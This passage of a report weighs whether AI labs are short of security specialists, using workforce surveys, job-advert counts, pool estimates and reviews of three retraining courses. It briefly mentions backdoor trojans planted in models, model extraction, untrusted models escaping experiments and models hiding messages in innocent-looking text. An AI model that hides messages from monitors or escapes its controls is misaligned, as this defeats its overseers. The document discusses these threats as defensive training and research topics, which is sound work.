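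These examples show that a misunderstanding can survive one explanation, but not that it would survive six months in the job. The first concerns outside contractors, who had other clients and a standard product to sell. The second is a single conversation in which the executive accepted the point as soon as someone made it. Neither example compares two employees of similar skill.

The reader replied that if the problem was that experts didn't understand the mission, a consultancy could teach organisations to brief and manage them, and the field would need relatively few people who understood both security and the mission. Another commenter objected that consultants aren't responsible when security fails, and that each organisation should have one person inside who is. Both could be right, since a lab might need a head of security who understands the unusual risks and has the authority to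 act on them, and a much larger team of good professionals who take their priorities from that person.

The first advantage Zabel and Muehlhauser give is attention to state attackers, but someone who has worked in counter-intelligence will also take hostile governments seriously, whether or not they have ever thought about AI catastrophe. Concern about the wider harm seems more distinctive. It would matter most when security conflicts with the lab's commercial interest, for example when a control would protect the public from a stolen model but delay a profitable release.

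Insisting that recruits care about catastrophic risk also usually means hiring someone less skilled, which the phrase "equally skilled" obscures. Suppose 200 people could do a certain job and ten of them care about catastrophic risk. If concern is unrelated to skill, the most skilled of those ten will on average rank about 18th among the 200. In work that depends as heavily on skill as tracing an intruder does, the recruit's motivation would have to make up for that gap.

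DasSarma gave a different reason to want shared aims, saying that they reduce the danger from insiders, as do background checks and keeping the organisation small. This is sensible up to a point, but a spy applying under a false identity can learn to talk about catastrophic risk before the interview, so professed concern is poor evidence of trustworthiness.

Motivation may matter more for whether someone takes the job. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected people already worried about catastrophe to mind the low prestige and unusual job description less. That was an advantage for a small funder in 2019, but it helps a lab less now that the lab can offer high pay and a famous name.

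### Who gains from reporting a shortage

Most of the people behind the early accounts knew one another or worked for organisations with close ties. Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked staff at 80,000 Hours and OpenAI for comments on their post, and sent interested readers to a form that 80,000 Hours ran and some Open Philanthropy staff could see. Jeffrey Ladish gave feedback on the post and later contributed to Bloomfield's review. In their introduction to *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) disclosed that Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and that Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky was working at Anthropic by the time of 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

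The accounts could still be true, and the speakers deserve credit for the disclosure. But the forum post, career review and podcast that make the same claim are not three independent sources. They may rest on only two pieces of evidence, one failed search and a set of unpublished conversations with labs. The speakers also wanted more people to enter the field. Open Philanthropy needed candidates, and 80,000 Hours was recommending a career whose value depended on the demand being real.

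The 2026 accounts come from outside this circle but have their own bias. Headhunters charge for finding scarce staff, and Falkenberg's firm sells advice on the risks those staff manage. Security staff benefit if employers believe they are hard to replace.

It is also easier for a lab to blame weak security on a shortage of staff than on its own reluctance to spend money or slow down. Two former American officials pointed to that reluctance in December 2026, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Brianna Rosen, who had worked at the National Security Council and studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, said neither company fully met RAND's SL3. Improvement would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow model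 development. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it.

If they are right, hiring more specialists would achieve little at a lab whose management won't accept the delays those specialists recommend. But both explanations could be true. Rosen also wanted the government to give labs specialised expertise and classified threat assessments, which suggests that some of what labs lack is hard to get by hiring.

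## What workforce statistics and job adverts show

Bruce Schneier said that the United States had hundreds of thousands of unfilled security jobs. The security industry has published figures like this for years, but they don't settle whether AI labs are short of staff. Their producers count different things, most of which have little to do with labs, and hardly anyone has tried to count the people labs find hardest to hire.

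### Where the shortage figures come from

The largest estimate of the shortage comes from ISC2, a membership body for security professionals. *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) estimated that 5.5 million people worked in security worldwide and that another 4.8 million were needed. ISC2 calculates this gap by asking professionals how many staff their organisations would need to be properly secure, then subtracting the number already working. A respondent who thinks a team of six should have ten members adds to the gap even if the employer has no vacancy and no money for one. This helps explain why the gap grew by 19 percent in 2024 even though the workforce had stopped growing and more employers were cutting their security budgets.

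ISC2 dropped its estimate of the workforce gap a year later. It explained in *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 people, that respondents now cared more about missing skills than missing staff. It doesn't seem to have published an estimate since, so its latest figure, 4.8 million, is more than two years old.

CyberSeek, an American project run by a government standards programme, the data firm Lightcast and the training company CompTIA, bases its figures on online job adverts. CyberSeek (2025) counted 514,359 listings in the year to April 2025 and calculated a supply-demand ratio of 74 percent. This means the country had enough workers for 74 percent of the security jobs employers wanted to fill, according to the definition in its *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map*.

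The estimated shortage of American security workers changes a lot from year to year. Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023) put it at 466,225. A year later, Security Magazine's *The cybersecurity industry needs an estimated 225,200 workers* (2024) put it at 225,200. The workforce had grown by only about 100,000 in that time, but employers had posted 29 percent fewer adverts. Many of the adverts were for fairly general jobs, such as network engineer, system administrator and software engineer, which were among the titles most in demand.

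The number of security jobs advertised over a year is also much larger than the number open at any one time. In early 2024 a US federal agency, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), had researchers search the main job sites. Its *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) gives between 14,000 and 55,000 security jobs open at one time, depending on the search terms. CyberSeek counted about 470,000 listings over the year to April 2024. If both are roughly right, the average advert stayed up for 11 to 43 days. The two counts use different definitions, and an employer may take an advert down without hiring anyone, but the comparison suggests that few of these jobs stay open for long.

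The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*, last updated in August 2026, counts 192,900 US jobs in the occupation in 2025 and forecasts 21 percent growth by 2035. It forecasts about 14,100 openings a year, roughly 4,000 from growth and the rest from people who retire or change occupation. These figures don't include an estimate of the shortage or show how long employers take to fill openings.

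The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* estimates that the market needed 12,900 more people in a year and that 9,100 entered it: 6,000 graduates, 2,500 people from certification courses and private training, and 600 apprentices. That leaves a shortfall of 3,800, down from 14,100 in the 2022 edition. But an annex to the same study estimates that only about 1,780 graduates a year go into jobs that official statistics class as cyber security professional. Counting only those graduates would raise the shortfall to about 8,000, more than double the published figure. The lower graduate count is probably too low, though, because many security jobs are classed as something else.

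The British survey separately measures a "skills gap". *Nine basic security tasks* (Heaton, 2026) reports that in the survey's 2026 edition, 57 percent of businesses weren't confident of doing at least one of nine basic tasks, such as making backups or setting up a firewall, up from 49 percent. Among large businesses the figure was 24 percent. The gap is mostly a problem for small firms where the office manager looks after the computers.

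None of these figures could show a shortage at AI labs, even a severe one. NCSES rounded CyberSeek's and ISC2's American estimates to the nearest 10,000 when it compared them, and all the labs together probably have too few security jobs to make a visible difference at that scale.

### One occupation or nine

NCSES wanted a count of American security workers that other researchers could reproduce, and its contractor estimated a range from 164,000 to 3,492,000. Federal surveys sort people by occupation, and only one occupation, information security analyst, is explicitly about security. The contractor picked out eight more that involve some security work, including database administrators, network support staff and managers of computer departments, then looked up both groups in a survey of employers and a survey of households.

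| Source (2022 data) | Information security analysts only | All nine occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of employers | 164,000 | 2,430,000 |
| Survey of households | 192,000 | 3,492,000 |

Using a different survey changes the estimate by 17 to 44 percent, while changing the definition multiplies it by about 15 in one survey and 18 in the other.

Neither definition fits a lab's security team well. The narrow one leaves out penetration testers (people who break into systems with permission) and information security engineers, because the official classification puts both under "computer occupations, all other". The broad one includes everyone who looks after a company database. None of the nine occupations covers software developers, although much of the work at a lab is software engineering, so even the count of 3.5 million might exclude some of Anthropic's security engineers.

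The CyberSeek and ISC2 estimates for 2023 fall between these extremes, at 1.18 million and 1.34 million American workers. Their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because they may share some inputs. ISC2's model uses figures from labour-market data firms, and neither organisation publishes its full method.

Estimates of Britain's security workforce also conflict, on a smaller scale. The government study put it at about 143,000, while official occupation statistics showed 83,700 in June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Cybersecurity Pros Surges 194% in Four Years*.

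### Whether there is a shortage at all

Critics of the gap figures argue that many employers would like more security staff but don't have the money to hire them. ISC2's 2025 survey gives this some support. A third of respondents said their organisations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately, and 29 percent said they couldn't afford people with the skills they needed. A hospital that wants ten security staff but can pay for only six has a shortage in RAND's sense only if it also struggles to find people at a reasonable wage.

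Pay data support the same conclusion. The median American information security analyst earned $112,000 in 2022 and $129,180 in 2025, a rise of about 15 percent while prices rose by about 10 percent. That is a healthy market, but employers desperate for hundreds of thousands of people would presumably have raised pay faster.

The organisations that publish shortage figures have a commercial interest in them, since ISC2 sells certificates and CompTIA sells training. SANS Institute, one of the best-known critics of the shortage claim, has a similar interest. Its paper *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reported that 60 percent of organisations thought "not having the right staff" was a bigger problem than "not enough staff", and concluded that employers should train the people they have, which is a service SANS sells. The question also made respondents choose between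 the two problems, although an employer could easily have both.

Layoffs are harder to reconcile with a shortage. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 24 percent of respondents said their organisations had laid off security staff in the past year, and 39 percent reported a hiring freeze. Layoffs were more common at organisations with over 10,000 staff (32 percent) and in cloud services (33 percent). This should help labs recruit, because big cloud companies employ the engineers whose experience is closest to securing a training cluster.

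Beginners have fared worst. In Britain, the share of security adverts open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2024. Across the G7 countries, junior job titles made up about 0.7 percent of security adverts, compared with 6.7 percent for senior titles, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026). American colleges awarded about 25,000 degrees and certificates in computer security in 2022, nearly four times as many as in 2012. That is well above the 14,100 yearly openings for analysts, though some graduates take other security jobs and some already work in security.

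This is consistent with low unemployment. In 2022, 1.2 percent of American information security analysts were out of work, but NCSES counted only unemployed people who had recently held a security job, so the figure leaves out anyone who finished a degree and never got a first job.

AI may be making it harder to start a career in security. In a survey of 856 security professionals who use AI at work, ISC2 (2026) found that 56 percent thought it had reduced the need for entry-level roles, although 53 percent also thought it was creating new ones. Among organisations where AI had changed team roles, SANS found the most cuts in security analyst roles, where many people learn the trade. If employers keep cutting these jobs, they will have fewer experienced people to hire in the 2030s.

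Complaints of a shortage look better founded for senior staff. Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026) reported that experienced professionals were the hardest to recruit in the SANS survey and that senior posts took longest to fill. The critics are probably right that the headline gaps exaggerate the general need for more people. But neither that exaggeration nor the difficulty newcomers have in entering the profession shows that a lab can easily find someone with fifteen years' experience.

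### What adverts measure

Counts of job adverts are more up to date than the official surveys, but they conflict. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 American security adverts in the first nine months of the year, 26 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest total in four years. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *The cyber talent shortage?* that 2025 had been unusually busy and that the 2026 total was only about 4 percent below that of 2024.

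Other counts rose. Help Net Security reported growth of 9.5 percent across the G7 in the six months to March 2026. CompTIA's *New tech job postings hit three-year high* (2026) showed active American adverts for security engineers and analysts rising 23 percent between January and April, while CyberSN's quarterly totals hardly changed.

This may be partly because CompTIA includes adverts left over from earlier months. If employers post 1,000 adverts a month and fill each job in a month, about 1,000 adverts will be up at any time. If each job takes two months to fill, about 2,000 will be up, though employers want no more people than before. The total alone therefore doesn't show whether a rise in active adverts comes from more demand or slower hiring.

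The mix of jobs is changing too. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) wrote in 2019 that employers needed people who could design secure systems and find hidden flaws, rather than more compliance officers. Since 2023, though, compliance and risk jobs have grown from 9.4 to 14.8 percent of American security adverts, according to CyberSN. Adverts for penetration testers fell by nearly half between 2025 and 2026. If other employers want fewer hands-on attackers and defenders, labs should face less competition for them.

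Demand for AI security engineers, by contrast, rose, with adverts more than tripling in a year. But only about 2,400 appeared in nine months, around 1 percent of the total, and most employers seeking these engineers are not AI labs.

Some jobs never appear in public adverts. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) reported that adverts for heads of security fell from 4,632 to 2,832. In the same year, headhunters described a frantic market for these people. Both could be true, because a company that hires a headhunter has little reason to advertise as well.

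The number of adverts on a lab's website is a poor measure of unfilled need. Two labs might each list 20 security jobs all year, but one fills every job within a month and posts another, hiring 240 people a year, while the other hires nobody. One advert may also cover several hires, or it may exist to collect applications for later. A lab that has given up on finding a certain kind of specialist may have no advert for one.

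Time to hire would be a better measure. CyberSeek reported in 2025 that security jobs took 21 percent longer to fill on average, presumably compared with similar jobs. A post that would otherwise take 50 days to fill would take about 60, which is a manageable delay. But this is an average over half a million listings, and the posts that labs struggle to fill could take far longer without noticeably changing it.

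Advertised pay is a little more informative. Anthropic advertises a minimum of $320,000 for a security engineer, 60 percent more than $199,850, the threshold for the best-paid tenth of American information security analysts. Labs are evidently not competing for the typical worker in these statistics.

### Counting the upper tier

The best-known count of top specialists is from 2010, when CSIS reported that the United States had about 1,000 people with the most advanced security skills and needed 10,000 to 30,000. The estimate came from interviews. CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap* repeated it nine years later and said the problems had persisted, but gave no new count.

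It is unclear what the original estimate, an informed guess about a different decade, covered. The 2019 paper presents 10,000 to 30,000 as the whole country's need. Ballenstedt's *30,000 Cyber Pros*, a news report written when the estimate came out, described it as the number the federal government needed. If that's right, the figure left out banks, technology companies and all other employers outside the federal government.

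RAND's definition, the top 1 to 5 percent of security workers, gives a much bigger group. CyberSeek put the American security workforce at 1.2 million in 2024, so that share would be 12,000 to 60,000 people, at least 12 times the CSIS count. The upper tier may have grown a lot since 2010, but RAND and CSIS probably also had different people in mind. Among RAND's interviewees, the government employer's share of four top people in 600 would be 8,000 nationally, and the intelligence agency's top 10 percent would be 120,000.

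Far fewer than the 12,000 to 60,000 people in the pool would be candidates for any particular post at a lab. The table below illustrates this in four steps. **All the percentages are invented**, and each applies to the people left after the step above.

| Step | Invented share | Starting from 12,000 | Starting from 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the right specialism | 20% | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| Would work for an AI lab | 25% | 600 | 3,000 |
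| Lives near an office or would move | 30% | 180 | 900 |
| Passes vetting | 70% | 126 | 630 |

Most of these people will be settled in their jobs. About 12 percent of staff at British security firms leave each year. If the same share of the final pool became available, all the labs together would have between 15 and 76 candidates a year for that kind of post, before interviews.

The result depends heavily on the starting number. With the same percentages, taking 1 to 5 percent of the 192,900 information security analysts gives a final pool of 20 to 101 people. Starting from NCSES's widest count gives 367 to 1,833. A lab with five such posts would have serious difficulty filling them from the smaller pool but could fill them comfortably from the larger one.

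The steps also aren't independent. Someone who spent fifteen years at the NSA has more of the right experience than most and has been through strict vetting, but probably lives in Maryland. Multiplying the shares as if they were independent could make the pool look too small or too large.

If the share willing to work for a lab rose from 25 to 50 percent, the final pool would double, just as it would if the entire upper tier doubled. Changing minds could be much quicker than training that many people. This is the best numerical argument for talent routing, but it assumes that advice or an introduction could persuade many of those now unwilling, and nobody has measured what share of them it could. An office near Washington might enlarge the pool as much by raising the share who pass the location step.

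### Checking a forecast from 2019

Along with their account of a failed search, Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated how many security experts the effort to reduce catastrophic risks would need. They put demand at roughly 3 to 15 in 2019, mostly for work related to AI. They thought it would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and that more than 75 was "plausible" if the leading AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated.

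The labs have grown. The Swedish figures on counter-intelligence hiring add up to 87 people at Anthropic and OpenAI between 2024 and mid-November 2026, and they cover only one specialism at two companies. If 5.2 percent of staff did security and related work, the share Anthropic reported, a lab with 1,500 staff would have 78 such people.

Zabel and Muehlhauser counted only roles that focus on reducing catastrophic risk and require significant security expertise. An engineer who protects model weights from a foreign state would surely qualify, but someone who secures the payroll system would not. Counter-intelligence staff are harder to classify, since many may lack the technical expertise. If only a third of the 87 qualify, the total is 29, already above 25 with three years to go. Whether it has passed 75 depends on how many of the labs' engineers count as working on catastrophic risk. On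 a generous reading, it passed 75 some time ago.

The forecast of growing demand was sound and, if anything, too low. It did not predict that the posts would be hard to fill, and the labs did manage to hire the 87 counter-intelligence recruits.

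## Courses that teach security to engineers and AI researchers

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser encouraged people worried about catastrophic risk to consider security careers, but said they didn't know what the training would involve or how many of those who tried it would succeed. Their best guess was that newcomers should learn on the job, in a top team at a company such as Google or at an agency such as the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ, though the people they had asked disagreed about this. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that people switch only if they could accept the risk of not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years.

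Since then, people connected with AI safety have announced at least three courses for those who want to retrain. The hours for the two bootcamps in the table are estimates based on eight hours of teaching a day, as in a typical timetable that one of the organisers published.

| | Book club | AI Security Bootcamp, London | Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | From April 2023 | August 2025 | Unknown |
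| Intended for | Software engineers with about three years' practice | People with machine-learning experience, mostly new to security | Newcomers to security, most of whom can code |
| Length | 22 weeks, part-time | Four weeks, the last one optional | Two to six weeks |
| Total time | 22 to 33 hours | 120 to 160 hours | 80 to 240 hours |
| Cost to participants | None | None, including travel and housing | None, with travel and housing help for some |
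| Known results | None | None | None |

### The book club and the programme it came from

Jason Clinton opened the club on 1 April 2023, after three years in charge of infrastructure security for Google's Chrome browser. It was for people who identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Clinton told them that there were too few skilled security people to meet demand and that the club was meant to help.

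Members read *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020), a free 555-page book on Google's methods. In the foreword, Michael Wildpaner argues that security engineers and reliability engineers, who keep large services running, are both trying to keep a system usable. A botched software release or a break-in can make a service unusable. The book is a sensible choice for software engineers because it starts from a problem they already have. For instance, a company recovering from a break-in wants to send out fixes fast, but the system that sends them out can spread a mistake just as fast.

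The club met by video for an hour every two weeks, about 11 times in all, and covered two chapters at each meeting. Clinton picked a theme from the chapters, asked members for their views and moved on after five or ten minutes, so each meeting had time for six to twelve themes. Longer discussions continued in a chat group. Members could bring up news stories and publicly known attacks, but not confidential cases from their employers.

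Clinton estimated that each pair of chapters would take one to two hours to read, or 11 to 22 hours in all. The meetings added 11 hours, for a total of 22 to 33 hours, or at most an hour and a half a week. The publisher lists a reading time of about 16.5 hours, in the middle of Clinton's range. That works out to under two minutes a page, which is quick for a dense technical book, and anyone who stopped to try things out would have needed much longer.

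The workload was light, but the course suited a narrow group. Clinton thought an engineer who had worked on real systems for about three years could keep up, and that someone with a master's degree in computer science but no practical experience might. When a reader asked which parts would be too hard for recent graduates, Clinton said all of it would be, because the discussion would move quickly from abstract ideas to how a real company might build and organise things, and people who had never worked at a company would be lost.

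At Google, the same reading had been the first five months of an 18-month programme. Clinton had built the Chrome team from security specialists and strong software engineers interested in security, and the programme was for the engineers. They also did practical work and shadowed security reviews, in which specialists look for weaknesses in a system. Clinton called the programme successful but didn't say how many engineers had started it, finished it or stayed in security. Three years is only long enough to run the programme twice in a row, so the numbers were probably small.

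A full-time employee works roughly 2,800 hours in 18 months. Not all of that time was training, but the engineers spent it alongside security specialists, on a team that defended against insiders and the skilled, patient attackers that states typically employ. RAND calls for this kind of experience from SL3 upwards, and reading cannot replace it. Clinton told prospective members that the club was "not sufficient to make a career transition to infosec", though it was a significant first step. They were also expected to practise on their own to get the full benefit.

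Eighteen months is also much less than the five years or more that Assante and Tobey thought it took to become a capable professional. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Clinton's engineers already knew how to build large systems, a good part of a security engineer's work, and Clinton claimed only to have moved them into security, not into its upper tier.

An AI lab could copy the Google programme, but that would take up the time of the specialists it is short of. If each trainee took three hours a week of an experienced colleague's time over 72 working weeks, six trainees would need about 1,300 hours, or roughly eight months of one specialist's work. That is worthwhile for six security engineers if they stay, but a lab whose few senior defenders are already overstretched may be unable to spare that time this year.

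### Four weeks in London

*Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (Gade, Michelfeit and Li, 2025) announced a course with 20 places, which the organisers expected to fill with both students and professionals. They wanted people who cared about AI safety, had experience of training or testing deep-learning models, and could write Python. A background in security was optional. Some of these people would have struggled in Clinton's club, which assumed several years of work on production systems but no knowledge of machine learning.

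Applicants filled in a form, took a simple coding test and talked to an organiser. Applications closed on 22 June, and the organisers aimed to reply by the end of the month. Successful applicants then had about five weeks to arrange a month in London, which was probably easier for students and people between jobs than for engineers working full-time.

The organisers planned three blocks of material. The first covered general security, including cryptography and ways of breaking it, the basics of securing the Linux operating system, and attacks on network protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. The second covered the machines and software that run AI, including containers (which keep programs on a shared machine separate), attacks through a supplier's code, application security, and day-to-day security operations.

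In the third block, participants would study attacks on the models themselves. One is a trojan, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and triggers later with a particular input. Another is model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. Participants would also study adversarial inputs, such as a photograph altered just enough to make a model misclassify it.

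Someone who has trained models should find this last block easier than a conventional security specialist would. But it has the least to do with the engineering jobs Anthropic advertises, which mostly involve networks, encryption and software pipelines. The second block is more relevant to those jobs, but a course of this length could spend only about a week on it.

A normal day began with a lecture or a close look at one serious flaw. Participants then worked in pairs on programming exercises until dinner and read in the evening to prepare for the next day. In the optional last week, they could take on a project with a mentor, such as building a defence, reproducing a well-known attack in a controlled setting, or trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

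The project may have been the most valuable part for a job applicant. Employers told RAND that security credentials were a poor guide to competence, so work they can inspect should count for more than a certificate of attendance. A portfolio seems to have helped Brian Gaudenti find work, although he also had long experience.

Good Ventures, which funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists a $223,134 grant to the AI company Conjecture for a four-week AI security bootcamp for 20 people. This is almost certainly the London course, since Gade worked at Conjecture and Open Philanthropy supported that course. The grant comes to about $11,200 a place.

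A free course still takes up participants' time. Someone earning $130,000 a year, about the median for an American security analyst, would lose $10,000 in pay by taking four weeks of unpaid leave. Yet the whole grant was smaller than the lowest salary Anthropic advertises for a security engineer, $320,000 a year. A funder could reasonably think the money well spent if the course led just one of its 20 participants to a lab security job that would otherwise have stayed empty, but there is no evidence yet that it did.

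### A day at the AI Security Forum's bootcamp

The third course, the AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security*, has the most detailed outline. Wrena Sproat and Caleb Parikh organised it as an entry point for people who want to move into AI security projects or bring more security knowledge to their current work. Applicants needed no background in security, though the organisers expected most to be comfortable with coding, basic networking or a command line. The Forum, better known for its events, offered meals and office space to everyone.

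It is unclear whether this bootcamp has run. The Forum invites people to express interest in a "future bootcamp", which could mean that one has already taken place, but it gives no dates, attendance figures or results. In December 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $42,807 for a multi-week security bootcamp for students interested in AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. No public source connects that grant to the Forum, and it may have paid for a different course.

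The outline covers ten days, most of which pair a past breach with a safeguard that might have prevented it. In the first week, participants learn to map the ways an attacker could get into a system, to check that a computer hasn't been tampered with, and to encrypt model weights while a processor is using them. They also study how timing or power consumption can leak information, and how software can be tampered with before it reaches its users. The second week is mostly about limiting what intruders can do once they are inside.

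One day in that second week covers NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017. Participants learn how it got in through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then copied itself from machine to machine. Many of the companies it hit had flat networks, in which almost any computer can contact any other, so a single infected office could bring down the rest. These networks lacked microsegmentation, which restricts each machine or service to the connections it needs.

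Participants build that safeguard in pairs from ten until six, with an hour for lunch. A simple exercise might start with ten virtual machines on one network. Each can contact the other nine, which gives malware 90 possible routes. The pair works out which connections the system really uses, say 12, and blocks the other 78. They then release a harmless test program on one machine and watch where it goes. If it still reaches the database, it must have used at least one of the 12 permitted connections, and the pair must decide whether the system can work without it. Teaching assistants help anyone who gets stuck. After dinner, participants may do a tabletop exercise, talking through their response to an imaginary attack.

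Seven hours of practice for each hour of lectures is a good ratio, and the task is realistic, since Anthropic has advertised for a senior security engineer to divide up the networks of its AI clusters. But a lab's training cluster is harder to divide than a tidy network of ten machines. It may have thousands of machines, the connections they need may change with each experiment, and a rule that blocks the wrong connection could stop an expensive training run. Much of the engineer's job is finding out what can safely be blocked and persuading researchers to accept it.

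Teaching from famous breaches also makes security look more orderly than it is. Participants know by ten in the morning which safeguard was missing, whereas someone investigating a live intrusion may not know for weeks. The course spends one full day out of ten, and part of another, on detection and response, the part of the job where people face that uncertainty.

The organisers' stated aims were modest. They wanted participants to be able to evaluate proposed security designs, judge whether safeguards would stop a sophisticated attacker, and contribute to technical discussions about protecting AI systems. These skills would be useful to a researcher or manager who works alongside a security team, but someone who runs the defences would need many more.

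### What became of the participants

None of the three organisers seems to have published how many people finished, what they thought of the course or what jobs they took afterwards. Clinton had talked of running a second round of the book club, split in two to suit more time zones, if the first went well. Readers later asked publicly how the first round had gone and whether there would be another, but got no reply.

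In 2026 the London organisers ran a shorter version of the course for experienced security professionals, and Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed an AI Security Bootcamp in San Francisco with an August deadline. The organisers probably would not have continued if they thought the first course had failed. But they may have changed the intake either because retraining newcomers had disappointed them or because they saw a better opportunity elsewhere.

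Even a complete record of the London course would leave a lot of doubt about how well it works, because it had only 20 people. If four of them had found jobs in AI security, the success rate of similar courses could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 percent. A funder would need results from several rounds to tell a good course from a mediocre one.

Some public information is available about the careers of three people, two of whom were connected with the book club. Clinton became Anthropic's first head of security in the month the club began, but was the club's teacher, already had 11 years of experience in security, and had very likely accepted the job before the first meeting.

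The second is Wim van der Schoot, whom Clinton thanked for prompting the club. The AI Security Forum's *About* page lists van der Schoot as an adviser and a security engineer at Anthropic, but doesn't give a joining date. Either way, someone keen enough to get a security course started was probably already heading for this kind of work.

The club attracted at least two people whom a leading lab wanted to employ, which is a point in its favour. But this is very weak evidence of the club's effect, because both might well have ended up at Anthropic without it. Judging that effect would require knowing what happened to the ordinary members, including any who dropped out after the second meeting or went back to their old work, and nobody has reported on them.

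The club might also have helped Anthropic with recruitment. A new head of security who spends 11 hours discussing system design with a group of engineers will get a fair idea of which ones to hire. There is no public evidence that Anthropic recruited anyone this way.

In the third case, a reader of Zabel and Muehlhauser's post commented that it had led them to apply for a six-month internal rotation at Google as a security engineer, which they were due to start the following Tuesday. This is the only one of the three cases in which someone names a cause, and it was career advice rather than a course. Google, which has its own security team, provided the training. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, more than 30 times what the book club required, and the reader presumably drew a salary throughout. Someone later asked how the transition had gone, but the reader didn't reply there.

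An engineer whose employer offers such a rotation should probably choose it over any of these courses. The courses are more useful to people without that option, such as academics or engineers at small companies.

Bootcamp participants would be competing with thousands of new security graduates for very few junior posts. After 160 hours of study, a participant probably knows less about security than most of those graduates. But participants can offer a lab their earlier experience of running large systems or training models, and the course teaches them enough about security to make that experience relevant.

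This favours Clinton's choice of intake over one that includes students. It also suggests that short courses could serve a smaller purpose by letting experienced people find out whether they like the work. The *Opportunities Board* lists "testing your fit" as one reason to attend the San Francisco bootcamp. A participant who learns in four weeks that security is not for them has avoided spending much longer finding out, but would count as a failure if the course were measured by placements.

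### Engineers who don't retrain

Labs and other organisations concerned with AI risk also need technical staff who don't specialise in security. One mentor, who has advised people in effective altruism on security and IT careers for several years, used to tell them they didn't have to retrain as machine-learning researchers, often to their relief. When interest in AI security grew, engineers began asking how to retrain for that instead, and the mentor gave them much the same answer.

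The argument is that the people who build and run a system largely determine how easy it is to protect. An organisation with an IT team and one security specialist is therefore likely to be safer than one with a security team and no other technologists. Organisations working on AI risk also need people to run the cloud systems where they test models. Engineers often change specialism, so someone who stays in software now can still move into security in a few years.

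The comparison between two teams fits a small charity better than a lab, which already employs plenty of engineers, but the point about who builds the system applies to both. Suppose a lab has 1,000 engineers, and each leaves a sensitive file on a badly protected machine once every two years. The security team then has 500 files to find each year. If a half-day course for every engineer halved the rate, there would be 250 fewer. The course would take 500 working days, a little more than two engineers work in a year. If the lab instead moved two engineers to the security team, each would have to find 125 files a year to match the course. These figures are invented, and the result depends on whether the course changes anyone's habits, but a short course for everyone could easily do more than retraining a few engineers.

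Careful engineers make fewer mistakes for an intruder to exploit, but they won't notice one who is already inside, and they can't do much about a colleague who has been bribed. Labs still need specialists for those problems, and short courses won't produce most of them.

AI researchers also lose more than software engineers do by retraining in security. An engineer still uses most of what they know, but an experienced alignment researcher who becomes a junior security engineer gives up a skill that is also scarce. For that researcher, the best result of a month in London might be to return to research and design experiments that are harder for an untrusted model to escape or a thief to steal from.

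## Efforts to bring experienced security professionals into AI

In 2023, 80,000 Hours recommended information security as a career for people who wanted to do good. It thought the career was underrated, so each talented newcomer could add a lot. It also saw little personal risk in trying, because anyone who failed to reach an important organisation would still have skills that other employers wanted. Bloomfield's *80,000 Hours career review* laid out a route for beginners: try some hacking exercises online, take a computing degree or an IT support job, move into a junior security post, and spend a few years learning from good colleagues. Beginners would move to AI labs and similar organisations later, partly because some of these were too small to train anyone.

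By 2026, 80,000 Hours was recommending AI security mainly to people who already had security experience or could get it quickly. It now thinks most people will find it much easier to learn what they need about AI than to become good at security. The AI knowledge is mostly conceptual, and people can teach it to themselves or pick it up at work. Learning to think like an attacker takes time and practice, and 80,000 Hours thinks the problems are too urgent to wait for AI specialists to do so. It also says that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience, and that they sometimes reinvent things security professionals worked out long ago.

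The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 advice also covered biology labs, governments and grant-makers, while the new guide covers only AI. The new guide still advises beginners to specialise quickly in one narrow area or join a research fellowship. But employers now advertise few junior security jobs, so newcomers who never get a job at a lab may not be able to fall back on other security work as easily as 80,000 Hours expected in 2023.

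80,000 Hours gives no data for its central claim, but others' accounts of training times support it. Clinton's programme at Google took 18 months to turn good software engineers into security engineers, while Nova DasSarma thought a strong engineer could pick up machine learning after joining Anthropic. The claim is most convincing for work that resembles ordinary security, such as controlling access to a cluster. Catching a model that hides messages in innocent-looking text requires knowing much more about how models behave.

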